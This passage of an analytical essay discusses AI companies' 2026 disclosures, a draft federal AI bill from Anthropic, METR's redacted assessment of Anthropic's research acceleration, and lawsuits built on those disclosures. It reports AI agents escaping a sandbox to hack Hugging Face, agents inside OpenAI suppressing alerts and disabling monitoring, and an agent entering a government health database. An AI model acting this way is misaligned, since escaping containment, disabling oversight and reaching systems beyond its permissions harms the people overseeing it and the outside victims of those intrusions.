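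- State legislatures and courts couldn't suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, the Encode lawyer, thought this would make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules.

Hashim also credits the draft with good provisions on company security, failures of containment and AI that automates AI research.

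Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the reply, with objections, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the section on pre-emption to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He noted that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for a bill without any pre-emption. He wanted courts to be able to act fast in an emergency, as they can over dangers at work, but with safeguards against abuse of that power. He was open to changing the threshold, which came from California law.

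Mowshowitz answered that workplace law supports a faster procedure, because officials can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He also thought an AI disaster might be impossible to undo, so the government should block first and argue afterward. The threshold borrowed from SB 53 has a further weakness. In that law, the figures of $1 billion and 50 people help define the risks a company has to plan for. A high threshold does less harm there than in an emergency power, where officials would have to show that a disaster of that size was about to happen. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and officials couldn't have used the power after it unless they could show that something far worse was imminent.

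The draft is unusually good evidence of what Anthropic wanted, because the company didn't write it for the public. Anthropic accepted the expense of evaluators and incident reports, but kept the government from setting standards and made a block hard to obtain. These choices fit a concern about losing design control much better than a concern about the cost of compliance. The draft is weaker evidence of why Anthropic wanted these terms, since a discussion draft also reflects guesses about what Congress will accept.

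The US government had recently used its power against Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, a decision Anthropic was fighting in court. The Trump administration had also sent it an export-control directive, after which Anthropic took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everyone. A company with that history could sincerely want a strong law and still insist that a judge approve each block. Hashim accepts that the draft probably came from this experience, but he takes it as a sign that Anthropic was putting its own protection first.

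Fear of a hostile administration can explain why only one department could act and why it would need a court order. It might also explain the ban on new standards, since officials could use new standards to harass a company they disliked. But it doesn't explain why the judge would weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it, or why a state court should lose its power to suspend a model. Commercial interest explains those terms more easily.

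Amodei's public position went further than the draft. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), he urged AI companies to slow down in a September essay on pacing the frontier, and argued that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of developing their successors. Cimino said some of those ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could go into a law. That is plausible for a bill already in circulation, but it meant that Congress was reading a less ambitious proposal than the one Amodei was making in public.

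### Warnings and incident reports

Few industries talk about the dangers of their products as openly as the AI industry. Johns-Manville sold asbestos products for decades without a warning label, whereas Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. A simple reluctance to admit hazards can't explain such statements.

General warnings about AI may do AI companies very little commercial harm. Critics quoted by Bloomberg have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hinting that its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. A customer who hears that AI might one day escape control has no reason to switch from Claude to ChatGPT, because the warning applies to both. A company is more likely to lose sales if it admits that a particular model has just attacked someone.

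On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, and hacked into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. According to Constantin, existing disclosure rules didn't cover the break-in, so OpenAI could legally have stayed silent.

Suppose that announcing an incident costs a company $50 million and being caught hiding one costs $200 million. Announcing is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of getting caught is above 25%. Hugging Face might well have traced the attack by itself, so OpenAI's announcement is only moderate evidence of candour.

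A more telling disclosure came later, in October, when OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable its monitoring. No outside victim was likely to expose this, though an employee might have. About a month later OpenAI published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

Some disclosures came late. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. OpenAI may have kept quiet, or it may not have noticed; a lawsuit alleges that the company took days to discover even the Hugging Face attack. The Australian case suggests that a company's own judgement about when to disclose may not be enough. In September OpenAI proposed a legal duty to promptly notify an organisation in writing once a model has got past the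 organisation's security and materially accessed protected systems or information.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that a developer can reveal a lot about its progress while still withholding information. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

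METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

A year earlier, METR (2025) had reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, and judged the redactions in that report justified on balance. The later redactions were heavier, which may be because the subject had changed. Evidence about how a company speeds up its research would help competitors, and perhaps make AI development as a whole more dangerous, while evidence about sabotage is less useful to them. Anthropic also let METR publish its estimate and disclose that there were redactions, which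 a company intent on hiding the acceleration wouldn't have done. Still, METR noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and outsiders can't check which is right.

Protecting trade secrets is a weaker explanation for a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but it also included a statement that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two, according to Brinsa. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. Competitors would have learned almost nothing from the extra sentence about uncertainty.

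The figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Anthropic may have left out the caveat to avoid saying so, or because its staff believed the estimate was too high. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in documents for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

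### How plaintiffs use the disclosures

Opponents of the companies have used their disclosures in lawsuits. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October cited its own account of the Hugging Face incident when they raised the danger of rogue agents. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business, under California's law against unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the defendants' own words, including Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites Anthropic's share-sale documents, filed that week,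 which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs accept these warnings and ask the court to stop the companies.

Anthropic had little choice about that last warning, because a company that sells shares has to describe the main risks to investors, who can sue if it leaves one out. A listed AI company therefore can't stay silent about every danger, even if it fears making an admission.

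California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites both the October report on disabled monitoring and the research that followed it. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

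No court has ruled on any of these claims, so nobody knows what the disclosures will cost. Rule 407 and its state equivalents give little protection, since they cover repairs more reliably than reports about what went wrong. If the most candid company attracts the most lawsuits, its rivals have a reason to say less. A law requiring every company to file the same incident reports would weaken that incentive, much as a compulsory label does.

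So far the lawsuits don't seem to have stopped OpenAI from publishing its findings. Eight states had already quoted its earlier disclosures against it when it published its research on how hard advanced models are to supervise, and Bonta cited the new findings within weeks.
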